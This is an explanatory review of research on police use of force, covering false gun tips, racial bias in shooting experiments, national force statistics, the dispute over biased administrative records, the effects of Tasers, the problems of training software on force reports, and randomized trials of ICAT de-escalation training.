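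The tip strongly changed the drift rate. After a false tip, the sight of a harmless object pushed people less strongly toward "don't shoot." In both experiments that used tips, the start point unexpectedly moved toward not shooting. To check whether their measure was faulty, the researchers ran another experiment in which they rewarded students for shooting or for holding back. The start point moved with the rewards as expected.

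An invented example, with shifts about the size of the estimated ones, shows how the two effects combine. With a threshold of 1.1, a start point of 0.5 and a drift rate of −2.3 for a harmless object, the formula gives a 7% chance of a mistaken shot. If a false tip weakens the drift to −1.5, the chance rises to 16%. If the officer also becomes more cautious about shooting and his start point falls to 0.43, the chance falls only to 12%, so his caution offsets only part of the tip's effect.

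Several participants said they had tried to ignore the tips. Johnson and colleagues suspect that these people overcorrected their initial leaning, but that the tip still changed the question they were trying to answer from "what is he holding?" to "is he holding a gun?" The experiment did not measure how people searched, so this is a guess, but it fits the explanations of Taylor's officers, who credited the hand movement and never mentioned the call. If the guess is right, telling officers to disregard unreliable tips will have little effect.

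Telling officers how uncertain a tip is might work better. In the Tamir Rice case, the caller said that the pistol was "probably fake" and its owner "probably a juvenile", but the dispatcher passed on neither remark. Johnson and colleagues propose that dispatchers ask callers how confident they are and relay the answer. In *McCann*, the European court criticized superiors for presenting guesses to soldiers as certainties. A software alert that reads "gun detected" without indicating its reliability would have the same defect.

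### Race: conflicting experiments

Most laboratory research on race and shooting uses a task that Joshua Correll, a social psychologist, and his colleagues introduced in 2002. Johnson's task derives from it and adds messages. Black and White men appear on a screen with guns, phones or wallets, and participants press one of two buttons, to shoot or not. Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020) summarize the Correll group's findings in *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*. Civilians were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and they mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men. Police officers showed the same bias in speed but not in errors.

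The diffusion model may explain the officers' results. When no message gave the man's race in advance, Johnson's officers started slightly closer to "shoot" for Black men. But they identified objects better than students did and required more evidence before deciding, so the bias rarely determined the outcome. They shot unarmed Black men 1.8 percentage points more often than unarmed White men, a gap that could be due to chance. A few officers had a starting bias four times the average. The bias disappeared when a message gave the man's race, perhaps because participants then had two seconds to prepare.

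James and colleagues doubt that the button-pressing task reveals much about police work, because it requires participants to press a button to hold fire, whereas an officer on the street holds fire by doing nothing. Still pictures also leave out a suspect's movement and manner. So between August 2012 and November 2013 they tested 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, in a realistic simulator, with modified Glock pistols and life-size filmed actors who talked, argued and sometimes fired.

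The results were the opposite. Officers took an average of 1.32 seconds to shoot an armed Black suspect after his weapon became visible, and 1.09 seconds to shoot an armed White one. They shot unarmed White suspects in 54 of 387 scenes (14%) and unarmed Black suspects in 2 of 274 (under 1%). The article describes this gap as slightly more than threefold, but by its own counts it is about nineteenfold. The article may have mistakenly reported the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which is about three.

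The same officers took a standard test of implicit bias, in which 96% associated Black faces with weapons. Their scores did not predict whom they shot. James and colleagues think the officers hesitated because they were worried about the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person. They think it less likely that the officers were trying to look unbiased, since nobody had told the officers that the study was about race.

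The Spokane experiment is weakened by its small number of scenes. Each officer saw at most seven scenes with an unarmed White suspect and five with an unarmed Black suspect. The researchers matched the scenes closely, but one or two confusing ones could still have produced most of the 54 errors. They reported checking whether results clustered by officer, but that check doesn't show whether errors clustered by scene.

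*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson and Gagnon, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in Milwaukee, in which 659 officers responded to video scenes using realistic handguns. Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White suspects when the suspects behaved calmly, but not when they were antagonistic.

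*Supplemental Materials for Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions* describes eight common situations that Milwaukee officers helped the researchers develop, including a traffic stop at night, a shoplifting complaint and a man looking into parked cars. Ten Black and ten White actors played the suspects. In the calm version of the night stop, the driver says he is going to get his registration, reaches into the glove box and pulls out either the registration or a gun, which he fires. In the antagonistic version, he first curses at the officer for making him late for work.

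About 19% of the variation in decisions to shoot was between situations, 12% between actors and 7% between officers. On average, then, the scene predicted whether an officer fired better than the officer's identity did. This is also the reason to doubt conclusions about race based on a handful of videos, in the Milwaukee experiment as well as the Spokane one. Pleskac and colleagues acknowledge that suspects' behavior in particular scenes may explain part of the race effect.

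The researchers had not expected the result for calm suspects. When they simulated 100 repeats of the experiment, assuming their estimates were right, the effect appeared in 81. Each officer saw the same situations several times, but the results held when the researchers analyzed only first viewings. When officers shot at calm, unarmed suspects, they fired an average of 2.4 shots at Black suspects and 1.6 at White ones. The suspect's race did not affect whether or when officers took hold of their guns.

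In the Milwaukee analysis, race affected the drift rate, after the object came into view, while the scene and the suspect's behavior shifted the start point. In Johnson's button task, the officers' bias appeared in the start point. Researchers therefore disagree about where race enters the decision as well as how much it matters.

*Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025), a critical review by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack on Replication Index, puts the Milwaukee gap at about 1.5 times, with a plausible range from no difference to double. Schimmack objects that the team collected these data in 2017, but some of its members published papers in 2019 that reported no anti-Black disparity in police shootings and did not mention the experiment. They later retracted one of those papers. His criticism concerns disclosure and gives no reason to distrust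 the Milwaukee result.

Both simulators used filmed actors and realistic handguns, so realism alone cannot explain why the Spokane and Milwaukee results differ. The Milwaukee study deserves more weight because it tested eight times as many officers and its analysis accounted for differences between scenes and actors. The cities and years also differ. James and colleagues finished testing before the 2014 police shooting in Ferguson, Missouri, which set off a national debate about race and force, and Milwaukee's officers took part afterward. If fear of public criticism had caused the hesitation in Spokane, one would expect more hesitation in Milwaukee, but the opposite happened.

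Button tasks also do not always give consistent results. In *Pulling away from the trigger*, a large study, participants were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, but equally likely to shoot unarmed men of either race. Answering questions about racial attitudes before the task may have made them more careful. Together, the experiments show that race can affect the decision to shoot in some scenes, but they do not support a single estimate of how much.

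### Distraction, fear and speed

Singh and colleagues asked why practice at the button task reduces racial bias in errors but not in speed. They suspected that practiced people still call the stereotype to mind and override it with effort. If so, taking away their spare attention should bring the biased errors back.

In an experiment described in CU Boulder's *Psychologists explore cops' decision to shoot*, 139 undergraduates practiced deciding whether to shoot, about half of them for 116 rounds and the rest for 16. They then did the task while a recorded voice read out a number on each round. In the easiest condition they ignored the voice, and in the hardest they had to say whether each number was higher or lower than the last. As the number task got harder, the benefit of practice disappeared, and trained students made as many racially biased errors as novices.

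The participants were students, not officers, whose training is longer and quite different from 100 extra rounds of a computer game. Still, an officer who is listening to the radio and shouting commands while watching a man's hands has more to pay attention to than the students did. Singh and colleagues suggest that departments train officers under the conditions they will face, including fear and fatigue.

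Fear also affects officers' decisions to shoot. Tactical Science's *The Anxiety Bias* describes a 2012 experiment by Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, in which 36 officers made shooting decisions under low and high anxiety. Under high anxiety, their heart rates rose and they shot surrendering suspects roughly 55% more often. Threat may work much like a false tip, by making an officer expect a gun.

Officers have to act quickly, which limits how well they can avoid these errors. The Spokane officers needed more than a second on average to fire at a weapon they could already see, and in that time an armed person can fire too. An officer who waits until he is sure may be shot, so officers are strongly tempted to react to the movement of the hand instead of the object in it. At least one Spokane officer fired before the suspect had drawn a weapon.

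In Johnson's first experiment, police officers were more accurate than students but slower. Officers made mistakes on 15% of rounds, compared with 21% for students, and took 614 milliseconds to respond correctly, compared with 561. The officers gathered evidence faster, but the rest of their response took about 66 milliseconds longer, perhaps because they were older.

Some of that accuracy may come from knowing where to look. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (2026), a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, reports that correct decisions are associated with precise attention to relevant cues, such as the suspect's hands. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71% as the encounter developed. In the diffusion model, looking at the hand improves the drift rate, which makes decisions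 faster and more accurate, whereas raising the threshold makes them more accurate but slower. The other remedy, from Taylor, is to choose tactics that give the officer more time.

### Officers, civilians and the choice of force

In the experiments so far, participants could only shoot or not shoot. *Improving Officer Decision-Making* (Exum, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), funded by the National Institute of Justice, also let them talk or use pepper spray or a Taser. The researchers put 64 officers and 101 civilians through the same three scenes. In the first, a homeless man with an apparent mental illness was in a park after hours and needed to leave. In the second, a suspect was about to stomp on an officer who had fallen. In the third, a man held a gun to an officer's head.

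Officers were less likely than civilians to use force, especially in the first two scenes. They were also more likely to try to calm the person down than to use pepper spray or a Taser. But when choosing between lethal and less-lethal force, officers chose lethal force more often than civilians did. That is not necessarily a mistake, since a Taser is a poor option when someone is holding a gun to another person's head.

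This comparison cannot show that police training caused the difference. People choose to become officers, and departments choose among them, so the two groups probably differed before anyone was trained. The same caution applies to the comparisons among officers. Officers with fewer years of service were more likely to use force on the homeless man, as were those who thought a suspension for excessive force would strengthen their friendships at work. The latter group also used force sooner. Personality mattered little, although irritable people were more likely to choose lethal over less-lethal force. Because the study tested many traits with 64 officers, some of these links may be due to chance.

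Exum and colleagues also describe an older experiment, Sousa, Ready and Ault (2010), which randomly assigned Las Vegas officers to go through training scenarios with or without a Taser. The Taser made no difference when suspects were passive. When suspects threatened possibly lethal violence, officers who carried one were about 31 percentage points less likely to use a firearm. An officer's actions depend partly on which weapons he carries, and a machine's designer would choose its weapons in advance. The result does not establish that the Taser was the safer choice, because nobody in a scenario can be shot.

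### From the simulator to the street

Random assignment lets researchers isolate causes that they cannot identify from police records. Real encounters that involve a report of a gun also differ from others in neighborhood, hour and suspect, and have more officers on the scene. Taylor varied only the report. His finding that a false gun report makes officers more likely to shoot an unarmed man is therefore among the firmest in this literature, and Johnson's experiments support it.

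The percentages themselves do not carry over to police work. Half the suspects in the Milwaukee experiment were armed, and officers fired in 53% of trials, so after a few scenes an officer has good reason to expect a gun in the next one. By the earlier calculation, an officer who expects a gun half the time will be 67% sure after an ambiguous glimpse. If only one person in a hundred were armed, the same glimpse would leave him about 2% sure. Simulators may therefore exaggerate how often officers shoot unarmed people.

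Simulators may understate officers' errors because nobody in them can die, and the anxiety experiment suggests that real fear would produce more errors. But they may overstate errors in another way. The researcher Judith Andersen told Blue Line, a Canadian police magazine, that her team had seen more errors with video than with live actors, perhaps because officers are more careful with a real person in front of them. Simulator evidence alone cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

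The button tasks also test a different decision from the one officers make. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, point out that their participants were supposed to shoot anyone with a gun, whereas an officer has to keep judging the threat, and a gun is only one part of it. An officer who followed the task's rule and shot every armed man would break the law.

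The number of people whom police shoot because of a false report depends on the size of the priming effect, how many gun reports are false, and how often false reports end with an officer facing someone who reaches into a pocket. Simulator experiments cannot measure the last two.

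## What records of real encounters show about when officers use force

Researchers use surveys of the public, counts of deaths, and officers' own use-of-force reports to study how often officers use force and how real encounters end. All of these sources have gaps, and software trained on police records will reflect the gaps in those records.

### How often police use force

The Bureau of Justice Statistics regularly surveys a national sample of people about their contacts with police. *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024) estimates that 49.2 million people aged 16 or older, 19% of that age group, had some contact with police in a year. About 749,000 of them (1.5%) experienced force or the threat of it, down from 1.9% in 2020. The share was 2.1% among people whose latest contact was a traffic accident or began with police approaching them.

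Most of this force was handcuffing. In that last group, police handcuffed 1.8% of people; pushed, grabbed, hit or kicked 0.6%; and used or pointed a weapon, or used some other force, on 0.2%. The survey does not cover people in jail, so it probably misses many of the roughest arrests. It also misses anyone police killed.

Private organizations count the deaths, mostly from news reports. *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026), an annual review by the advocacy group Campaign Zero, reports at least 1,314 deaths in 2025, down 5% from 1,383 in 2024 and the first fall in six years. Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026) reports 1,201 deaths in 2025 and 1,271 in 2024. The two counts come from separate organizations' databases, both called Mapping Police Violence. They differ by about 9%, but both show deaths falling by about 5%.

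Counts of deaths caused by police differ partly because they include different kinds of deaths. The Washington Post counted only fatal shootings, and its database stopped in 2025, while Mapping Police Violence also includes other kinds of force and some accidental deaths, according to Kiowa County Press' *Fatal police violence may have declined for the first time in years*. Official death records are less reliable than these counts. Kaste's *More Than 17,000 Deaths Caused by Police Have Been Misclassified Since 1980* reports that public health researchers estimated that more than 17,000 deaths caused by police since 1980 had been officially attributed to other causes, though criminologists reserved judgment on the method.

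Since 2019, the FBI has asked agencies to report every incident in which an officer kills or seriously injures someone, or fires a gun at or toward someone. Reporting is voluntary. USAFacts' *What FBI data says about law enforcement use-of-force* reports that 12,035 of 19,277 agencies took part in 2025. Participating agencies employed 78% of officers that year, compared with 46% in 2019 and 80% in 2024.

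The FBI may publish results without conditions only if coverage reaches 80% and nonresponse is no higher than 30%, according to its *Part B. Statistical Methods*, a filing with the White House budget office. The nonresponse rule may explain why there were still no national totals after coverage reached 80%. In 2021 the program was at risk of closing before it had released any statistics (Police Magazine, *FBI May Shut Down UOF Database Over Lack of Agency Participation*, 2021). The FBI's figures therefore describe only the incidents that agencies chose to report. In 2025 about 30% of the reported incidents ended in a death and 60% in a serious injury, and in the rest an officer fired without hurting anyone.

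### Encounters that end in force

Police are far more likely to use force when they make an arrest than in an encounter without one. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) cites an earlier estimate that police use some force in roughly 20% of arrests.

Resistance also predicts force, but the amount reported depends on who describes the encounter. In each of the five years of FBI data, agencies most often reported passive resistance, such as ignoring an order. Attempts to escape came next, then showing a weapon. People who have had contact with police describe even less resistance. In the 2022 survey, 0.2% said they had physically resisted, such as by pulling away from handcuffs, while 2.1% experienced force or the threat of it. Roughly nine in ten people in the second group therefore did not report resisting physically. Some may have played down their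 resistance, and police handcuff many people who cooperate.

Campaign Zero estimates that 52% of the people police killed in 2025 had a firearm and 22% were unarmed. Its "unarmed" category includes bystanders, people holding replica guns, and drivers who crashed while evading police.

Two-thirds of the killings in 2025 followed a call for service, such as a 911 call. People who showed symptoms of mental illness were a fifth of the dead, and 89% of their killings followed such a call. Campaign Zero doesn't count an alert from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, as a call for service, so anyone studying how automated alerts lead to force would have to find those cases separately.

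The rate at which police kill people varies widely by state. In 2025, police killed 1.36 people per 100,000 residents in New Mexico and 0.08 in New Jersey, a seventeenfold difference. New Mexico also had the highest average rate over the previous twelve years. Neil, Bushway and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Fatal Police Shootings*, note that states where more people own guns tend to have more police shootings. This could be because officers there meet more armed people, because they expect to, or both.

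How often officers shoot at people also varies with their assignment. *An Assessment of Deadly Force in the Philadelphia Police Department*, which George Fachner and Steven Carter led for the US Justice Department's COPS Office, covers 364 incidents between 2007 and 2013 in which Philadelphia officers shot at people. In an average year, about 1.6 of every 100 patrol officers fired at someone, compared with 3.0 in the narcotics strike force, 4.6 in the major crimes unit and 5.3 in the highway patrol. Of the 454 officers who fired, 68 did so in more than one incident. Nearly half of the shootings with a known time took place between 8 p.m. and midnight.

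These figures are mostly shares of the encounters that went badly, not the risk that an encounter will go badly. In Philadelphia, 213 of the 382 suspects (56%) had a firearm. An armed person's chance of being fired at was about 18% if officers met 1,000 other armed people in those seven years without firing, and about 2% if they met 10,000. Nobody recorded how many they met, so the Philadelphia data cannot show how dangerous it was to meet the police while armed, or how often officers held back when they could lawfully have fired.

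### Threat-perception failures in Philadelphia

Of the 382 suspects, 59 had no weapon. The COPS Office team classed 29 of those cases as threat-perception failures. Another 20 unarmed people were in physical struggles with officers, six had toy guns, three were accomplices of armed suspects, and an officer shot one by accident.

Threat-perception failures therefore made up about one in thirteen of the cases, or one in eleven with the toy guns added. The true share could be higher, because the team classed the weapon as unknown in 22 cases, for example when the suspect had escaped or an officer reported seeing a gun that nobody found. Officers may have mistaken phones for guns in some of these cases. If all 22 people were unarmed and officers had misread every one of them, the number of threat-perception failures would rise from 29 to 51.

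The team also compared threat-perception failures by race and found them in 25 of 285 shootings of Black suspects (8.8%) and one of 32 shootings of White suspects (3.1%). Among shootings of Black suspects, the rate was 6.8% for White officers and 11.4% for Black officers. None of these differences was statistically significant, and one more case would have doubled the rate for White suspects.

Even with larger numbers, the comparison would be hard to interpret because it uses shares of shootings. Suppose officers became quicker to shoot armed Black men but mistakenly shot the same number of unarmed ones. The share of mistakes among shootings of Black suspects would fall, and the department would seem to have improved. The shooting data would also omit a case in which an officer pointed a gun at a man with a phone, recognized the phone and lowered the gun.

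The files had weaknesses. Investigators recorded interviews as typed notes. Internal affairs waited for the district attorney to decline charges before interviewing the officers who had fired, so most were interviewed three months or more after the shooting. The investigators concentrated on whether an officer had followed policy and largely ignored tactics, such as whether he could have stayed behind his car. Taylor's simulator experiment showed that even an officer's fresh account is a poor guide to causes.

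Counts of deaths would leave out most police shootings. Philadelphia officers hit the suspect with 18% of their shots. They killed 23% of the suspects, wounded 47% and missed the rest.

### The dispute over race and police records

National figures show large racial differences in force. Campaign Zero found that police killed Black people at 2.6 times the per capita rate for White people in 2025. These figures do not establish how much of the gap comes from officers' decisions to use force rather than from differences in who encounters the police and why.

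Roland Fryer, a Harvard economist, tried to separate the two in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2019). He used records of street stops in New York, the federal contact survey and police files on shootings from several cities. Black and Hispanic people were more than 50% more likely than White people to experience some force in their interactions with police. Adjusting for the circumstances and the person's behavior reduced the gap but did not remove it. For shootings he found no racial difference, with or without adjustments. In Houston, he compared people whom officers had shot at with people arrested for offenses such as assaulting or evading an officer. Fryer suggested that some officers prefer to discriminate but seldom do so with a gun, because the consequences for them of an unjustified shooting can be so severe.

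Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo argued in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020) that comparing how often officers use force against the Black and White people in police records can hide discrimination or even make it appear to run in the opposite direction. The records include people whom officers stopped or arrested, but not people whom officers saw and left alone. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds than White people, the two groups in the records are not comparable.

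In an invented example, police make 100 serious stops of Black people and 100 of White people, for reasons such as suspected robbery, and use force in 20 stops of each group. They also stop 100 Black people for minor matters, such as loitering, that they ignore in White people, and use force in five of those stops.

| | Black people: stops | Black people: force | White people: stops | White people: force |
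|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious stops | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Minor stops | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All stops | 200 | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| Rate of force | | 12.5% | | 20% |

Police used force on 25 Black people and 20 White people, and the five extra cases happened only because of discriminatory stops. Yet an analyst who had only the totals would conclude that police were gentler with Black people, because they used force in 12.5% of stops of Black people and 20% of stops of White people. The records can also hide bias in officers' decisions to use force. If officers had used force in 24 of the 100 serious stops of Black people instead of 20, the overall rate for Black people would be 14.5%, still well below the 20% for White people.

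Adjusting for circumstances helps if the records show which stops were serious. The analyst can then compare only serious stops and find the same 20% rate of force for both groups. But officers record the reasons for their own stops, and a suspicious officer may describe a minor stop as serious. Even with perfect descriptions, the comparison shows only how officers treat people after stopping them. It leaves out the five people who would not have faced force if they had been White.

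Records of police stops don't show how many of the people stopped would not have been stopped if they were White. Knox and colleagues derived a correction that requires an outside estimate of that number. Without one, they could only calculate a range within which the effect of race on use of force must lie.

Federal survey data show the same kind of dilution. In 2022, 3.7% of Black people who had contact with police experienced force or the threat of it, compared with 1.4% of White people, a ratio of 2.6. As a share of all residents, Tapp and Davis's figures give about 0.58% and 0.28%, a ratio of about 2. Here the wider denominator narrows the gap because White people were more likely to have had contact with police (20% against 16%). In particular, they were more likely to have called the police, and people who call for help seldom experience force. Both ratios are valid, but the first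 compares risk among people who had contact with police and the second compares risk among all residents.

The objection makes Fryer's finding of no difference in shootings weak evidence of equal treatment, but it does not prove that police shootings are biased. His Houston comparison group consisted of people whom police had chosen to arrest, some of them for offenses that depend heavily on the officer's word. The objection is weaker where officers have little choice about whom they meet, as when a caller reports a man with a gun. Most fatal encounters now begin with calls. But callers also choose whom to report, and their mistakes can enter the data before any officer arrives, as with the call that led to the arrest of Henry Louis Gates Jr.

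### Different officers on the same beat

Bocar Ba, Knox, Mummolo and Roman Rivera got around this problem in *The Role of Officer Race and Gender in Police-Civilian Interactions in Chicago* (2021) by studying millions of daily patrol assignments, which exist before any encounter, instead of stops. The department made these assignments largely by fixed rules and rotations, so the researchers could compare officers who had worked in the same area at the same time of day. They could also count what each officer did on a shift, including shifts on which nothing happened.

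Black officers used force about a third less often than White officers in comparable conditions, and they made far fewer stops and arrests. Most of the difference was in encounters with Black civilians. It came largely from discretionary stops and arrests for petty offenses, so much of the gap in force probably arose before anyone resisted. Hispanic officers also made fewer stops and arrests and used force less often than White officers, but the differences were smaller. Female officers used force more than a quarter less often than male officers.

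Officers facing similar conditions therefore used very different amounts of force, and a court reviewing one incident at a time could not see this difference. The comparison does not establish which officers acted correctly, because an officer who makes fewer stops may prevent less crime or may bother fewer people without preventing less crime. It also still depends on officers to report the force they use.

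### Did Tasers replace gunfire?

The Las Vegas training experiment gave some evidence that Tasers prevent shootings, but it had only 32 officers in each group and took place on a training ground. A policy change in Chicago allowed a test in real encounters. Until March 2010, only sergeants and field training officers there carried Tasers. The department then issued about 400 more to patrol officers, aiming for one in every patrol car.

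Ba and Grogger compared how force changed among patrol officers with how it changed among sergeants and training officers, who had Tasers throughout. They used the second group's trend to estimate how force among patrol officers would have changed without the new Tasers. If, for example, Taser incidents rose by 50 a month among patrol officers and by 10 among sergeants, the estimated effect would be 40 more incidents a month. The method assumes that the new Tasers did not affect the sergeants. That may not be quite true, because patrol officers with their own Tasers have less reason to call a sergeant who carries one.

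An officer with a Taser could use it instead of a gun, his hands, or talking. Using it instead of a gun would make police force less deadly. Using it instead of talking, because talking takes time, would add force to encounters that used to end without any. Ba and Grogger cite the phrase "lazy cop syndrome" for this worry.

At first, Taser use rose sharply and other force fell little, so most of the new Taser use added to the total amount of force. In 2012 the department bought a new model and required officers to recertify, using training materials that by then covered medical risks and officers' legal liability. Taser use dropped and settled at about twice its level before 2010, and officers began to use Tasers more often in place of other force, both milder and more severe. Over the whole period police injuries fell, but neither the number of injured civilians nor the injury rate per incident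 changed. Ba and Grogger found no evidence that officers fired their guns less. Their shorter paper, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019), also found that Taser use rose greatly and gunfire did not fall.

This is better evidence about street policing than the Las Vegas result, though police fire guns so rarely that a small reduction would be hard to detect. Earlier studies had the same problem. One covered only 13 uses of firearms by the Washington State Patrol in three years. Force incidents there rose from 269 in the year before Tasers arrived to 469 in the year after, but the study had no comparison group, so other changes could explain the rise.

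Chicago's early pattern adds to the worry that police would overuse robots with less-lethal weapons. A department that buys such a robot to avoid shootings may use it mostly on people officers would otherwise have talked to. Less-lethal force can also kill. Campaign Zero found that about 8% of police killings in 2025 involved a Taser, sometimes along with other force.

### Training software on force records

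Records of past incidents are poorly suited to training software to recommend what a good officer would do, partly because the officers who used force write the reports. In Chicago, officers may use a Taser on a person they class as an "active resister" but not on a "passive resister", and their reports use the same categories. An officer who has just used a Taser therefore has a strong reason to describe the person as an active resister. Software trained on these reports would learn that Tasers almost always follow active resistance, but that pattern may reflect the policy more than what people did.

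Reporting rules also keep many encounters out of the records. Chicago officers did not have to report force against cooperative or passive people unless someone was injured or claimed to be. Only 15% of the 36,112 reports from 2005 to 2015 involved minor force or none, and Ba and Grogger suspect that many such incidents went unreported. Their data also contained no incidents with juvenile suspects. A program trained on these reports would have no examples of force against a child like Tamir Rice and few examples of an officer talking someone down.

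This absence matters most for decisions to hold fire. Of the 356 Philadelphia suspects whose race and armed status were both known, 297 (83%) had a weapon. A program that labeled everyone as armed would be right 83% of the time there, but it would mislabel every unarmed person. Most people police meet on the street are unarmed, so the same program would nearly always be wrong there.

The hardest part of the data to repair is the labels, which mark each past decision as right or wrong. The obvious source for them is what officials decided afterward. Prosecutors charge officers in roughly 4% of killings, by Campaign Zero's estimate, so labeling every uncharged killing as proper would train a program to treat about 96% of killings as proper. Sources can also classify the same facts differently. A BB gun counted as a weapon in Philadelphia, but Campaign Zero counts a person with one as unarmed,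 so the same shooting could be labeled correct in one dataset and a mistake in another.

People subjected to force give yet another set of labels. In the federal survey, 40% of those who experienced force or the threat of it in their latest contact with police said it was necessary, and 38% said it was excessive. Some answered yes to both questions or to neither.

A developer could fix part of this by sampling whole shifts, as the Chicago researchers did, so that the data include uneventful encounters and show when officers held back. Someone would still have to judge, case by case, whether holding back was wise.

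## Field trials of de-escalation and decision training

Police records can show how often officers use force, but not whether the same officers could have used less of it. To find out, a department can train some officers before others, in random order, so that researchers can compare how the two groups behave on the street. American police took up de-escalation training largely without such evidence. By 2022 more than 90% of the country's police academies taught it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Effective Is Police De-Escalation Training?*

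Engel, McManus and Herold (2020), in *Does de-escalation training work?*, searched for evaluations in every profession and found 64, mostly in nursing and psychiatry and none in policing. Trained staff usually reported better attitudes, but the effect on their behavior was less clear. Some studies found no change or a change for the worse, and many had no comparable group of untrained staff.

### What ICAT teaches

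ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics) is one of the leading police courses. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) released it in 2016 for encounters with people who are behaving erratically, perhaps because of mental illness, drugs or acute distress, and who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. The man outside the store would not fall within its scope until the officer learned that he was holding a phone.

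ICAT is built around PERF's Critical Decision-Making Model. The model's five steps run from collecting information to acting and reassessing, and are nearly identical to the College of Policing's. A pocket card, *Critical Decision-Making Model (CDM)*, prompts officers at the assessment step to ask whether they need to act immediately or call for more resources or a supervisor. If the first attempt fails, officers repeat the steps, which trainers call "spinning the model".

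De-escalation tactics are meant to give officers time to look again at a person's hands, wait for a colleague or start talking. PERF's *ICAT Module #5* (2018) summarizes them as "distance + cover = time". According to an old rule of thumb among trainers, someone with a knife can run 21 feet in about a second and a half, roughly the time an officer needs to draw and fire. An attacker moving at that speed would take two and a half seconds to reach an officer who has stepped back to 35 feet, and longer to reach one who has moved behind a car, because the attacker must go around it.

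ICAT teaches officers to keep adjusting the space between themselves and a subject, which it calls the reaction gap, instead of relying on a fixed distance. The course also teaches a "tactical pause", in which officers share what they know and agree on a plan, and active listening, which means trying to understand the person before answering. *ICAT Presentation* (Brickell, 2026) lists attitudes the course challenges, including "We don't have all day" and the idea that moving back is a retreat.

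### The Louisville trial

Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*, tested the course in Louisville, Kentucky, where 1,049 officers took a two-day version in 2019. The department wanted to train everyone, which ruled out a permanent control group, so the researchers used a stepped-wedge design. They sorted nine patrol divisions into three similar groups, which received the training one after another in random order.

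| Divisions | Feb–May 2019 | May–Aug 2019 | Sept–Nov 2019 | Dec 2019–Apr 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 and 8 | In training | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| 4, 5 and 7 | Untrained | In training | Trained | Trained |
| 2, 3 and 9 | Untrained | Untrained | In training | Trained |

Divisions that are still waiting serve as the comparison group, as the sergeants did in the Chicago Taser study, but here the effect is a percentage. If force fell from 20 people a month to 14 in trained divisions and to 18 in untrained ones, the estimated reduction would be 22%, the gap between 14 and 18. The researchers' statistical model makes this comparison across all divisions and months:

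log(expected number of people subjected to force) = division effect + time effect + β × trained

After ICAT training in Louisville, divisions used force on 28.1% fewer people, civilian injuries fell by 26.3%, and officer injuries fell by 36%. The 28.1% figure comes from β, the coefficient on "Trained", a variable that is 0 before a division's training and 1 afterward. The percentage change due to training is e^β − 1, where β was −0.329 and e^−0.329 is 0.719. CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's program-rating site, rates ICAT "Effective" based on this study alone.

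The estimates are imprecise. Based on the published standard errors, the plausible reduction in people subjected to force ranges from 8% to 44%. The reduction in officer injuries is the largest of the three headline results but also the least certain, with a plausible range from 60% fewer injuries to 1% more. Force rose after training in two of the eight geographic divisions.

The trial also randomized only three groups, which can go in six orders, so even the order most favorable to ICAT had a one-in-six chance of being drawn. The narrower error margins depend on the assumption that, without the training, force would have followed the same trend in every division. During the trial, Louisville restricted traffic stops in August 2019 and added detail on de-escalation to its force policy in October. A citywide change should affect trained and untrained divisions alike, but the traffic rules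 may have mattered more in divisions that made more stops.

By December 2019 all divisions had been trained. Officers used force on 110 people in the first four months of 2020, down from 157 in the same months of 2019. That is a large drop, but part of it came during the pandemic, and there was no longer a control group.

Arrests fell by 11.5% after training, which matters because officers use much of their force while making arrests. Relative to arrests, force fell by about 19%, with a plausible range from a 37% decrease to a 5% increase. Arrests for serious violent crime did not fall measurably, which suggests that officers had not stopped pursuing dangerous people. The trial was too small to show an effect on shootings, since Louisville officers fired their guns in nine force cases in 2018 and ten in 2019.

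### The Indianapolis replication

Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, repeated the test in Indianapolis. The department trained 1,563 officers between May 2022 and May 2023, again in three groups, this time with two patrol districts in each. Because it was short of staff, it cut the course from at least 12 hours to eight by dropping the practice scenarios. Many officers had already covered de-escalation in other courses, and fewer than half said that ICAT taught them anything new.

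Officers nevertheless used force on 19.6% fewer people in the period up to about a year after the last group's training, and the number of people injured fell by 25.2%. With six more months of data, the reductions were 18.3% and 21.8%. The number of incidents in which an officer was hurt did not change detectably. The Indianapolis evaluation therefore replicated the Louisville results on force and civilian injuries, but not on officer injuries. The same two researchers led both evaluations, so a replication by a separate team would be stronger evidence.

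The estimated effect on force depends heavily on how one treats arrests, which fell by 15.3%. After accounting for the fall in arrests, force fell by about 5%, too little to distinguish from no change, and injuries to civilians fell by 11.5%. These smaller figures are the better estimates of ICAT's effect if arrests fell for unrelated reasons, such as staff shortages or less crime. But if ICAT taught officers to settle more encounters without an arrest, the full reductions are attributable to the training.

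The design gives some support to the larger figures. Engel and colleagues estimated the falls in arrests and force the same way, from the timing of the training, so anyone who credits ICAT with reducing force has reason to credit it with reducing arrests too. But another change in the city on a similar schedule would distort both estimates.

The period before training is an awkward baseline because it includes a surge in force during the first year of the pandemic. The Northeast district had by far the most force before training and accounts for about 45% of the citywide drop in the raw monthly averages. Its numbers may have fallen partly because they had been temporarily high.

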